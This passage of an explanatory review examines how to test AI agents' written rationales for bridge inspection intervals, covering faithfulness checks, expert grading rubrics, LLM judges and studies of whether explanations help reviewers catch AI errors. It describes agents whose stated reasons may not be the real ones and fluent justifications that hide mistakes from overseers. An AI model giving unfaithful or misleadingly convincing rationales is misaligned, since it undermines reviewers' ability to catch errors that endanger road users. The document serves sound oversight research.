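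Darji and Darji go further and write that the agent's sequence of steps guarantees faithful reasoning. But the agent may have copied the verdict that its data tool attaches to each rating. They could test this by leaving the rating at 2 and changing the verdict to compliant. If the flag disappeared, the agent was following the verdict, even though the original argument for flagging the bridge would still be sound.

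A checkable argument is enough when a reviewer examines every decision, can verify the facts, and has a rule that determines the answer. It is less useful for a priority score, because the same reasons could support a 62 or a 72. The reviewer also can't tell that a fact is missing from the argument unless they know what else to look for.

Faithfulness matters once people use one rationale to judge how the agent will handle other cases. Suppose an agent correctly gives an old bridge a 12-month interval and cites its scour rating of 3, but chose 12 months because of the bridge's age. A reviewer can safely approve that decision, but if the next bridge is new and has the same scour rating, the agent may give it 24 months. An agency that reads 100 rationales and then lets the agent handle 3,000 more bridges is relying on it to decide those cases for the same reasons it stated in the first 100.

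The tests can support that reliance, but only for the factors and kinds of bridge they cover. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes average behaviour and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. A new model, prompt or set of documents can change which factors drive the decisions, so the agency would need to rerun the tests after each change.

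## Having domain experts grade the rationales

Changing an agent's inputs can show which factors affected its decision, but not whether an engineer would consider them good reasons. An agent might faithfully report that it chose a long inspection interval because a bridge's deck is new, even though the river is undermining the piers. A bridge expert has to judge whether such reasons are good, usually by grading a sample of rationales. The value of the grades depends on how the agency chose the sample, what it asked the graders to judge, and whether other experts would have given the same grades.

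### Setting up the review

The agency first draws its sample at random, because a developer who picks the examples will tend to pick good ones. If the agency is worried about a rare type of bridge, such as one that a flood could undermine, it can divide the inventory into groups (strata) and draw some rationales from each.

It then hides anything that could sway the graders. Graders who know that a bridge later deteriorated may find a low score foolish. Graders who know that software wrote a rationale may be stricter or more lenient than with a colleague's. Graders should also see the bridge's record and write down their own interval before they read the agent's argument.

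A rubric sets out what earns each mark. A useful model is the one from *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 software engineers graded AI-written findings about why other AI agents fail. The rubric described each mark from 1 to 5 for correctness, depth, evidence and actionability, and included rules for awkward cases. For example, a finding that claimed a widespread pattern but cited only one or two examples could score no higher than 3 for evidence. All the findings had the same layout, so the engineers couldn't tell from the format which system had written them. They had about two hours for 23 findings. At that pace, one grader would need nearly nine hours for 100 bridge rationales.

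At least two experts should grade the same rationales separately, so that the agency can measure how closely they agree. They should also grade some comparison rationales, such as ones written by engineers or generated from the bridge record with a template, without knowing the source of each rationale. Written comments are also worth collecting, because a developer can't tell what to fix from a mark of 2 alone.

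### The Connecticut review

Samsami and Khajehdehi had one licensed bridge engineer grade 100 of the Connecticut agent's rationales. The engineer had inspection experience and a certification from the National Highway Institute, FHWA's training arm. The sample covered the full range of priority scores, and the engineer did not know which bridges had later deteriorated. The engineer gave each rationale a single mark that covered whether it was sound, identified the governing factor, and fitted the score and interval that came with it.

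| Mark | Number of rationales |
|---|---|
| 3 (excellent) | 79 |
| 2 (good) | 19 |
| 1 (weak) | 2 |
| 0 (poor) | 0 |

The mean is (79 × 3 + 19 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 100 = 2.77.

The engineer's comments are less favourable than the marks. The most frequent comment was that the agent's intervals were too long for bridges with low scour codes, since scour can bring a bridge down suddenly. The engineer also pointed out the inconsistent intervals and warned that an agency may change an interval but must never drop inspections. The engineer added that federal standards require evidence for any interval beyond 24 months, and complained that the agent had no repair history. Without the dates and details of past repairs, an inspector can't explain why a deck has no protection or why a substructure rating has gone up.

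These comments are hard to reconcile with the marks. An interval that is too long for a scour-prone bridge is a dangerous mistake, yet only two rationales scored below 2. Samsami and Khajehdehi don't report how many rationales received each comment. If the most frequent complaint applied to more than two rationales, the engineer must have rated some of them good or excellent while disagreeing with the interval.

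The instructions made that possible, because a rationale can fit its interval perfectly even when the interval is wrong. The engineer also seems to have made allowances for the agent, describing its performance as above average given the information it had. That is a reasonable way to grade a model's reasoning, but a hazard the agent misses is just as dangerous to road users when the agent had too little information to catch it.

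Samsami and Khajehdehi regard the review as direct evidence that an inspecting engineer can audit the agent's reasoning and largely endorse it. The marks support the claim about endorsement, at least for this engineer, but they are weaker evidence that an engineer can audit the reasoning, because nobody measured how many of the agent's mistakes the engineer missed.

### What a sample of 100 can reveal

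The engineer endorsed 98 of the 100 rationales by rating them good or excellent. For a random sample, the Wilson formula gives a range of plausible values for the whole inventory:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share endorsed, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.98 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 93% to 99.4%. For the 3,365 bridges the agent scored, that means about 20 to 235 rationales this engineer would not have endorsed.

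Rare faults are a bigger problem. If a fault affects 1% of rationales, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is

(1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A sample of 100 rationales has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no example of a fault that affects about 34 Connecticut bridges. The agency would need to grade about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one example. These figures assume that the grader always recognises the fault. If the grader recognises it only half the time, grading 100 rationales will fail to reveal it about 61% of the time.

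The absence of poor ratings also doesn't rule out poor rationales. When a random sample of 100 contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or roughly 100 bridges.

All these figures assume that every rationale had the same chance of selection, which may not be true of a stratified sample. Suppose that 5% of the bridges are high priority, 35% medium and 60% low, and that the engineer graded 34, 33 and 33 rationales from the three groups. To project the results to the inventory, the agency has to weight each group by its size:

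estimated share of weak rationales = sum of (group's share of inventory × share of its sample that was weak)

If both weak rationales came from the high-priority group, the estimate is 0.05 × 2/34, or 0.3% (about 10 bridges). If both came from the low-priority group, it is 0.60 × 2/33, or 3.6% (about 120 bridges). These group sizes are invented. Samsami and Khajehdehi don't give the actual sizes or say which groups the two weak rationales came from, so nobody can project the 98% to the inventory with confidence.

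Stratifying by priority score also does little to ensure that the sample includes enough scour-prone bridges, especially if the agent gives scour too little weight and scores those bridges low. An agency that worries about scour should sample scour-prone bridges as a separate group.

### High marks for an uninformative score

The engineer gave the rationales 2.77 out of 3, even though the agent's ranking was no better than chance on two of the three outcomes. Both results can be right because the engineer graded the arguments without knowing what happened to the bridges. Four of the paper's ten example bridges received a score of 42, and all four had ratings of 6 or 7 for every component. Two of the four decks later declined. A sensible paragraph about fair condition and moderate risk could have earned full marks for any of these bridges.

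Experts can't easily catch this kind of failure, because they tend to share the agent's assumptions. Many engineers would agree that an old bridge with heavy traffic deserves more attention. If age and traffic turn out to be poor guides to which ratings will fall, an engineer who believes in them will give high marks to a rationale that relies on them. The engineer's and the agent's mistake can be corrected only by checking which ratings actually fell.

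The review also can't show that the agent's rationales are better than template text. Samsami and Khajehdehi contrast them with the calendar and the statistical learner, which give no reasons. The rule-based index would be a stronger comparison, because software could turn its points into a sentence such as "Priority 43, mainly because the deck is rated 4 and the bridge is 87 years old." If engineers gave such sentences an average of 2.7, the agency would have little reason to pay for a language model. If the marks varied as little as Connecticut's, 100 rationales of each kind would be enough to estimate the difference to within about 0.13 points.

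In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in industrial maintenance. Their questions describe sensor readings that triggered an alarm on a machine, such as a pump or chiller, and ask which cause or repair fits. Five experts rated 27 explanations by the model Mistral Large from 0 to 10, mostly favourably. In a separate test, the researchers reversed the comparisons in the alarm conditions, so that "above" became "below", and made "none of the above" the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old answer 63% of the time, and two other Mistral models did so about half the time.

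The experts did not grade any explanations of the reversed cases, and Mistral Large was not among the models in that test, so the explanations they liked may have been sound. But an expert who sees only ordinary cases cannot tell whether a model is reading the conditions or recognising a familiar pattern. Adding some altered records to the sample would help.

Experts notice faults that a fact-checking program would miss. In one explanation, every reading was accurate, but the agent took a pump motor's steady speed as a sign of normal operation and blamed a pressure sensor for the alarm. The expert gave it a 2 because that alarm is meant to find motors that should be changing speed but aren't.

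### Why some graders agree and others don't

With only one grader, the Connecticut review can't show whether a second engineer would have given similar marks. Simple percentage agreement wouldn't settle the matter either. Two graders who each endorse 98% of the rationales, and choose the exceptions at random, will agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

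A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the two graders agreed on 98% of rationales, kappa would be only about 0.49. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and can handle any number of graders.

For the 12 software engineers in the study by Manglik and colleagues, alpha was only 0.10. Averaging all 12 ratings of each finding helped, giving a reliability of 0.60 on a scale where 1 means that the averages contain no grader noise. A standard formula links the two kinds of figure:

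reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of graders and r is the reliability of one grader. If 12 graders have a combined reliability of 0.60, r is 0.11. Reaching 0.80 would take 32 such graders, and marks from only one would be mostly noise.

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that moderate forums, settle refund disputes and review encyclopedia edits. Two annotators scored 100 of the agents' justifications, with up to one point each for correct facts, sound logic and completeness. The paper reports a kappa of 0.87.

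Differences between the rubrics explain part of the gap. Checking whether a stated fact appears in the record is less subjective than judging the depth of an explanation, which is partly a matter of taste. Lee, On and colleagues (2025) also used concrete grading criteria in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. They gave two groups of Korean lawyers 44 AI predictions of court rulings, along with a list of the issues in each real judgment. The lawyers recorded whether the AI had raised each issue and reached the court's conclusion on it. Their alpha was 0.87.

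Breaking a grade into yes-or-no questions isn't enough to make graders agree, though. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of student responses, the human graders' agreement (alpha) on economics tasks was 0.68 for a yes-or-no question about form and 0.17 for one about the argument. The lawyers also had a court's ruling to compare against, which probably mattered as much as the format of the questions.

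The choice of items matters too. Sakib and colleagues balanced their sample between successes and failures, so some justifications were presumably much better than others. The software engineers graded findings from two good reports, which averaged 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. A simple model shows how much this can matter:

reliability = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from graders)

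Suppose each grader's marks have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Reliability is then 0.10 if the true quality of the items has a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.86 if that standard deviation is 1.5. The same graders, making errors of the same size, can therefore have low reliability on one sample and high reliability on another. Connecticut's marks were so close together that alpha could have been low even if a second engineer had applied the same standards.

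The kappa of 0.87 from Sakib and colleagues is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on only the 20 justifications, out of 100, that both annotators graded. If chance agreement was 50%, one more disagreement would have lowered kappa by 0.1.

Expert knowledge can still be useful when graders disagree, but low agreement can hide real differences in quality. Manglik and colleagues took the two reports that had tied in the ratings and gave each to six other engineers, who used it to improve an AI agent. The engineers with one report raised the agent's success rate by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for those with the other. The groups were small, and in a second trial on harder tasks the difference was only about two points and could have been chance.

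### Checking an LLM judge against experts

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often leave most of the grading to an LLM judge, a language model that scores text against a rubric. Samsami and Sayed compared the judge in their grounding study with a licensed engineer, who rated 75 answers without knowing which model had written each one or what documents it had received. The rank correlation, a measure of how similarly the two ordered the answers, was 0.77. The judge was stricter by 0.41 points on average, and 62 of its 75 scores were within one point of the engineer's.

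A judge this accurate can detect the gap of roughly 1.5 points between answers with and without documents. It is less reliable for scoring individual answers, since 13 of its scores differed from the engineer's by more than a point on a five-point scale. The sample also included many useless answers and many correct ones, which almost any competent judge can tell apart. The judge had a reference answer for every question, but no such answer exists for a bridge's priority score.

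Sakib and colleagues report an even higher correlation of 0.92 between their LLM judge and human scores, but they gave the judge the key facts and the correct verdict. A bridge agency could similarly have an engineer list the governing facts for a sample of bridges. The judge would then check the rationale for those facts, which is much easier than working out what they should be.

An LLM judge's accuracy varies with the question it is asked. *PHMForge* (2026) had an LLM judge and human experts rate 30 test scenarios about industrial equipment. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.71 on whether the reference answer was correct but 0.55 on whether the scenario was realistic, and the judge consistently overrated realism. Lee and colleagues found that LLM judges were more lenient than lawyers because the LLMs accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right one but different. An LLM judge grading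 bridge rationales could similarly accept the code for scour vulnerability in place of the scour condition rating.

LLM judges may also reward length. Manglik and colleagues used a language model to identify unsupported findings in several reports, then removed those findings. The judges preferred the original version in 13 of 16 comparisons. An inspection agency that used such a judge could push developers toward longer rationales with more unsupported claims.

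Overall agreement can hide the errors that matter most. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an LLM judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 yes-or-no rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. Suppose that experts fail 20 of 200 bridge inspection rationales, and an LLM judge fails 12 of those 20 and nine of the others. The judge agrees with the experts 91.5% of the time, yet it passes 40% of the rationales they failed. An agency that uses a judge as a safety check should always report the percentage of expert-failed rationales that the judge passes.

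Measuring it requires many bad rationales. The Connecticut sample would be a poor choice, because a judge that passed everything would agree with the engineer 98% of the time. An agency can add rationales from weaker models, or rationales with deliberate errors, and have the experts grade those too.

### The wind-turbine "Expert Score"

The name of a score can make a judge's marks look like an expert's. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (Malikussaid and Gohar, 2026) describes a system that finds defects in photographs of wind-turbine blades and writes maintenance reports. The paper reports an "Expert Score" of 8.6 out of 10 for the full system and 3.3 for a general-purpose model.

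Those scores are averages of grades from GPT-4o, not from a human expert. The researchers told it to act as a certified wind-turbine maintenance engineer and to grade factual accuracy, technical language and the usefulness of the recommended steps. As a check, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the reports for 20 images, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.91. The models therefore ranked the reports similarly, but this doesn't show that an engineer would agree or that the models gave similar marks, because a model that always scored two points higher than the other would still correlate perfectly with it.

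GPT-4o also compared each report only with the list of defects from the system's own detector, which found 87.5% of the defects on average across the four types. A report could therefore earn full marks for accuracy even if it left out a defect that the detector had missed.

Human experts did check two other parts of the work. A domain expert measured the share of recommendations that came directly from the retrieved maintenance procedure, which rose from 41% to 89% when retrieval was added. A large rise was likely, since the version without retrieval had no procedure to draw on. A consultant also reviewed 95 of the AI-written reports in the training data and accepted 78. Neither check tested whether the blade diagnoses in the finished reports were correct.

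This matters because Malikussaid and Gohar suggest that the system is approaching the reliability needed to schedule maintenance without mandatory expert review. A maintenance manager who took "Expert Score" literally might think that experts had already supported dropping that review. Anyone who sees such a score should find out who gave it, what the graders could see, and how many reports they graded.

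### A rubric for inspection rationales

A single mark, like the one in Connecticut, can't show whether the trouble lies in the facts, the rule or the reasoning. An agency can avoid this by grading each part separately:

| Part | 2 marks | 1 mark | 0 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Every fact matches the latest record | A minor fact is wrong or undated | A fact that affects the decision is wrong |
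| Clause | Cites the clause that applies and states what it requires | Names the right standard but not the requirement | Cites no clause, or one that does not apply |
| Inference | The decision follows from the stated facts and clause | The grader has to supply a missing step | The decision does not follow |
| Omissions | Covers every item on the checklist or marks it as unknown | Leaves out a lesser item | Leaves out an item that could change the decision |

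Before seeing the agent's text, an engineer reads the bridge's record and writes the checklist of what a sound rationale has to mention. For a bridge over water, it would always include the scour condition. Graders should also treat an unstated assumption as a fault. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) does this for engineering problems, scoring whether an answer states its assumptions and whether it introduces unjustified premises.

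Graders then rate the severity of the worst error on a separate scale:

- **0:** no error.
- **1:** an error that makes the rationale less clear but does not affect the decision.
- **2:** an error that could put the bridge in the wrong place in the queue.
- **3:** an error that could delay an inspection beyond the legal limit or leave a serious hazard unexamined.

Severity should never be added to the other marks, because good marks elsewhere could cancel it out. The earlier rationale, which recommended 48 months for the river bridge without mentioning its scour rating of 3, gets 2 for facts and 2 for inference because the facts it states are right and the decision follows from them. It gets 0 for the clause, which doesn't apply at that scour rating, and 0 for omissions. Its total is 4 out of 8, and its severity of 3 is recorded separately.

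The weak rationale for bridge 4582 also scores 4 in total. Its facts are accurate, but it names the standard without stating the requirement, skips a step in the argument and doesn't mention scour. If the grader looks up the scour rating and finds nothing wrong, the 24-month interval is within the limits and the severity is only 1. That rationale needs a rewrite, while the one for the river bridge would allow a four-year wait for an inspection due within a year.

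## Measuring whether rationales help reviewers catch errors

An engineer can give a rationale full marks and still approve the wrong interval because of it. To find out how often this happens, an agency has to test reviewers on decisions whose right answers it already knows. Researchers take a mix of right and wrong recommendations and randomly assign reviewers to two groups. Both groups see the bridge's record and the standard, but only one group sees the agent's rationales. Each reviewer accepts or rejects every recommendation, and the researchers calculate two figures for each group:

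catch rate = wrong recommendations rejected / all wrong recommendations

false rejection rate = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

An agency needs to measure both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. A rationale that makes reviewers more suspicious or more trusting in general will move both rates in the same direction. The aim is a higher catch rate without many more false rejections.

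### What inspection studies have measured

Samsami and Khajehdehi did not run this experiment on the Connecticut agent. Their engineer saw a rationale for every bridge in the sample, so there was no comparison group without rationales. They still conclude that the agent's rationales support the human oversight that deployment requires. They also argue that a ranking an inspector can question and overrule is more deployable than an opaque one, even one that is somewhat more accurate. Both claims assume that inspectors who read the rationales will overrule the agent when it is wrong.

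*Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal* (2025) describes a system that identifies possible defects in culvert images and explains its choices. Eight non-specialists and two experts from the New York Canal Corporation agreed with the reasoning for 68% of the areas it picked. They also reported whether they thought it had missed any significant defects, so a defect they also overlooked would not have lowered the score. These figures measure agreement with the system, not whether its explanations helped people find its mistakes.

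The most relevant inspection experiment took place in an electronics factory and used marked-up images instead of written rationales. Most of the evidence on written rationales comes from other areas, such as medicine, fact-checking and exam questions.

### Accuracy can rise while catches stay the same

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Without rationales, reviewers accept 850 of the 900 right ones and catch 40 of the 100 wrong ones, so they judge 89.0% correctly. They then judge the same recommendations again with rationales. These results are invented:

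| Recommendation and first judgment | Number | Judged correctly with a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 850 | 98% (833) |
| Right, rejected | 50 | 80% (40) |
| Wrong, missed | 60 | 20% (12) |
| Wrong, caught | 40 | 70% (28) |

Reviewers now judge 913 recommendations correctly, raising their accuracy to 91.3%. The whole improvement comes from rejecting fewer correct recommendations, 27 instead of 50. This saves engineers some pointless arguments, but reviewers still catch only 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations and let the other 60 through.

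The two sets of 60 errors also differ. The rationales helped reviewers catch 12 errors they had missed, but led them to dismiss 12 they had caught. If one of the dismissed errors involves severe scour at a river bridge, the public may be less safe even though the catch rate hasn't changed.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure called balanced error verifiability, which is the plain average of the four percentages:

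(0.98 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.67

The 850 easy cases count 14 times as much as the 60 missed errors in the accuracy figure. The balanced score gives each row a quarter of the weight, so reviewers can't do well just by agreeing with an agent that is usually right.

Zhu and colleagues treat 0.5 as the level of random guessing, but a reviewer can also score 0.5 by accepting everything, or by ignoring the rationales and repeating every first judgment. An agency should therefore publish the four percentages alongside the average. It also needs a control group that judges the recommendations twice without rationales, because people sometimes change their minds on a second look. If the control group also scored 0.67, the rationales would have contributed nothing.

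### More accurate models, less visible errors

Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge whether a model's answers to competition maths problems were correct. The 40 answers were split equally among the four kinds in the table, which are based on how language models had judged the answers unaided. Each student judged eight answers without the model's justification and eight with it. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them.

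That is 127 correct judgments out of 152 compared with 123, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test gives no sign that justifications helped students who could already check the answers well, though it doesn't establish that they did harm. Language models answering without time to reason improved far more, from 55.0% to 84.8%, because they had little basis for an answer without the justification.

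For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human readers with three language models, whose judgments agreed moderately with the students' (a kappa of about 0.5). Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest balanced scores, mostly because they scored lower on wrong answers. Training can have the same effect. After one small model learned to produce the kind of answer people prefer, the share of previously missed errors that readers caught on school maths problems fell from 72% to 60%.

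Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing removes clues that something is wrong. Another possible reason is that a stronger model's remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where any reader would struggle. The balanced score separates out the errors that readers could catch unaided, which only partly corrects for this.

A more accurate model can still be worth having even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If an upgrade cut the agent's errors from 100 to 50 and the catch rate from 40% to 20%, 40 errors would get through instead of 60. That improvement is proportionally smaller than the drop in the agent's errors, and the agency would have to rerun its reviewer test to measure it.

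Rewriting the justifications in numbered steps, formal prose or simpler language did not reliably help. All three styles lowered the balanced score on school maths for every model tested. Making the model sound less certain did not help much either, because models often fail to detect their own errors.

New information did help. For maths, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers and pointed out where they differed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. An inspection agency could similarly print the results of its automatic checks beside the rationale, including a warning that the record contains no scour rating.

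### The missing fact

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of mistake readers notice. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and its caption was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of these texts unchanged and edited the rest to remove a necessary step, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. Each of 800 online participants read one text and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

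| Text | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 16% |
| Omission | 39% |
| Contradiction | 69% |
| Invented detail | 66% |

Of the readers given clean text, 16% found fault with it. An omission raised that share by only about 24 percentage points, compared with more than 50 for each of the other two types of error. Readers who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as strongly as readers of clean text did. For 27.5% of the texts with an omission, the reader missed it and reported high agreement or trust, about twice the share for the other errors.

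The river-bridge rationale has this kind of fault because it leaves out the scour. A careful reader can find a contradiction from the text alone, but not an omission, because nothing in the text points to it.

Bridge engineers should do better than Park's participants, who had no inspection standard to compare the text with. The engineer in the Connecticut review noticed that the agent had no repair history. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate for engineers, but in inspection too, omissions are likely to be harder to spot than contradictions.

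Participants also reported errors less often when the wording was more confident, in 50% of hedged texts, 47% of neutral texts and 41% of confident texts. These figures seem to include texts without errors, because they average about 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of error. Part of the decline may therefore be due to fewer false alarms. Agreement and stated trust hardly changed with tone, so an agency that only asked reviewers how much they trusted the agent would have missed the effect.

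Automatic checkers also miss omissions more often than contradictions. Six models found between 30% and 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Detection of omissions rose from 31% with a general prompt about errors to 79% with a prompt that described the types of error, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also led to false alarms on half the clean texts. For bridges, the checker could use the checklist of required facts that engineers write for grading.

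### Whether reviewers read the rationale

A rationale can't help a reviewer who doesn't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict whether university students would finish their degrees. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and made a final choice. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option, and 87% of the participants who received it didn't follow it. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

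The hidden instruction probably makes participants look more careless than they were, because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them. Still, a reviewer who already favours a 48-month interval may give the least attention to a rationale that supports it.

Participants were no more accurate on the cases they spent longer on. They were right in 75% of the cases they finished in under two seconds and 67% of those that took more than twenty seconds, presumably because hard cases take longer. An agency therefore can't treat the time a reviewer spends on a page as proof that they checked it carefully.

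### Comparing reviewers with and without explanations

Three papers compared people who received AI advice alone with people who also received an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used logic questions from the American law-school admission test. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used fact-checking. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested factory workers and radiologists, and its explanations were heatmaps highlighting the parts of an image most relevant to the AI's prediction.

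| Task and explanation | Wrong advice caught: without → with | Right advice accepted: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Law-school questions, AI-written text | 27.5% → 47.5% | 62.5% → 89.2% |
| Fact-checking, text explaining the verdict | 64.5% → 60.5% | 72.8% → 76.1% |
| Fact-checking, text explaining the AI's uncertainty | 64.5% → 67.9% | 72.8% → 71.4% |
| Factory products, heatmap | 86.4% → 96.9% | 93.5% → 98.6% |
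| Chest X-rays, heatmap | 57.7% → 50.8% | 72.4% → 82.1% |

The levels in different rows aren't comparable because catching an error on the law-school questions meant rejecting the AI's answer and choosing the right one, while on the fact-checking task it only meant asking for more research.

The law-school result is the best evidence that written explanations can help. Cohen and colleagues gave ten questions to 80 university students in four groups. ChatGPT-5 got six of the questions right and four wrong. Its explanations helped students follow good advice and recover from bad advice. Students who saw these explanations answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the answers and 60% for the AI alone. Explanations by human experts helped less, and students who saw them recovered from 36.2% of the errors.

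But each group had only 20 students, so the recovery figures are 22 and 38 out of 80 judgments. Both come from the same four wrong answers, and other wrong answers might have come with more persuasive explanations. The paper also prints identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, which may be a copying error, and it reports comparisons between pairs of groups only for accuracy. Even with the explanations, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

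The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants with AI-written explanations recovered from 16.2% of errors, the lowest figure for any kind of AI support, though the differences were not statistically significant. In a separate test, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they read the explanation, which made them more confident.

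In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims, and the AI's verdict was wrong on half of them. Participants could use the verdict or do more research. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to how often they used a wrong verdict. Sun, one of the researchers, also includes the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), so the two publications count as one result.

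Everyone could open two source documents in the same window. In the group without explanations, 83% opened both, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without changing how many errors people caught. That could save time when a rationale summarises the record accurately, but a reviewer who relies on a rationale that leaves out the scour may never open the page that mentions it.

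### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

The factory experiment is the closest to real inspection work. Workers at a Siemens plant checked images of electronic products for defects, making 9,600 assessments in all. Everyone saw the AI's quality score and a reference picture of a product without defects, and a randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps. Workers with heatmaps took no longer than the others and found 93% of the defective products, compared with 82% for those without.

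A heatmap makes the AI's claim easy to check, because the worker can compare the marked spot with the reference picture. To check a written claim that a bridge's foundations are stable, the reviewer has to consult another document or possibly visit the bridge. The factory result is therefore encouraging for explanations that point directly at the evidence, but we can't assume it holds for paragraphs of text.

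That result didn't fully hold for another set of images. Senoner and colleagues ran the same comparison with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. Radiologists who saw heatmaps had a higher balanced accuracy (83.8% compared with 79.1%), but the share of the AI's wrong predictions they overruled was seven percentage points lower. The improvement came from accepting more of its correct predictions, much as in the invented bridge example. The drop in errors caught may be noise, but there is no sign that heatmaps helped radiologists catch mistakes.

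### Citations that seem to support the answer

The closest parallel to a rationale that cites a standard comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians dermatology questions. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own answer. They also marked whether each source supported CORA's answer.

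Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the help was worth having overall. The risk appears in the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong:

| Did any source seem to support CORA's wrong answer? | Physicians who kept their own right answer |
|---|---|
| No | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Yes | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When CORA was right and physicians were wrong, they corrected their error 77% of the time if the source seemed supportive, compared with 34% if it did not. Physicians therefore followed CORA more often when its citation seemed convincing, whether or not CORA was right.

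The study can't show that the citations caused this. The physicians judged the sources themselves, and those who had already accepted CORA's answer may have been more likely to see support for it. No physician saw CORA's answers without citations. The numbers are also small, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. A bridge engineer who would have chosen 12 months might similarly accept a 48-month recommendation that quotes a real provision, if the engineer doesn't check whether the provision applies.

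Other clinical studies also give reason for caution. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also reports Umerenkov and colleagues' finding that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

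### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested experts with planted errors. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these errors were suitable for analysis. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

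They disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Similarly, more reviewers might miss a 24-month interval in place of 12 than a 48-month one, although both break the federal limit.

The experts rarely changed their own scores afterwards, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. They had already scored the videos, and keeping a sound first score is the right response to bad advice, which makes the low revision rates less worrying. However, the experts also made limited use of good advice.

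If bridge reviewers start from the agent's recommendation, however, and notice a problem but leave the interval unchanged, the error goes into the inspection schedule. A trial should therefore record the interval each reviewer finally approves as well as any objections.

The experts' average error did fall from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's unaltered scores. But Dong and colleagues had no group that rescored the videos without AI, so practice may account for some of the improvement. For the same reason, we can't tell from the 44% whether the AI's written reasons made the planted errors easier or harder to catch.

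### Ease of checking and the reader's knowledge

These results seem less contradictory when we consider how much effort checking takes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The law-school questions fit this pattern well because they are hard to solve, but each contains everything a student needs to test an argument step by step. In the factory, the heatmap narrowed the search to one part of the product.

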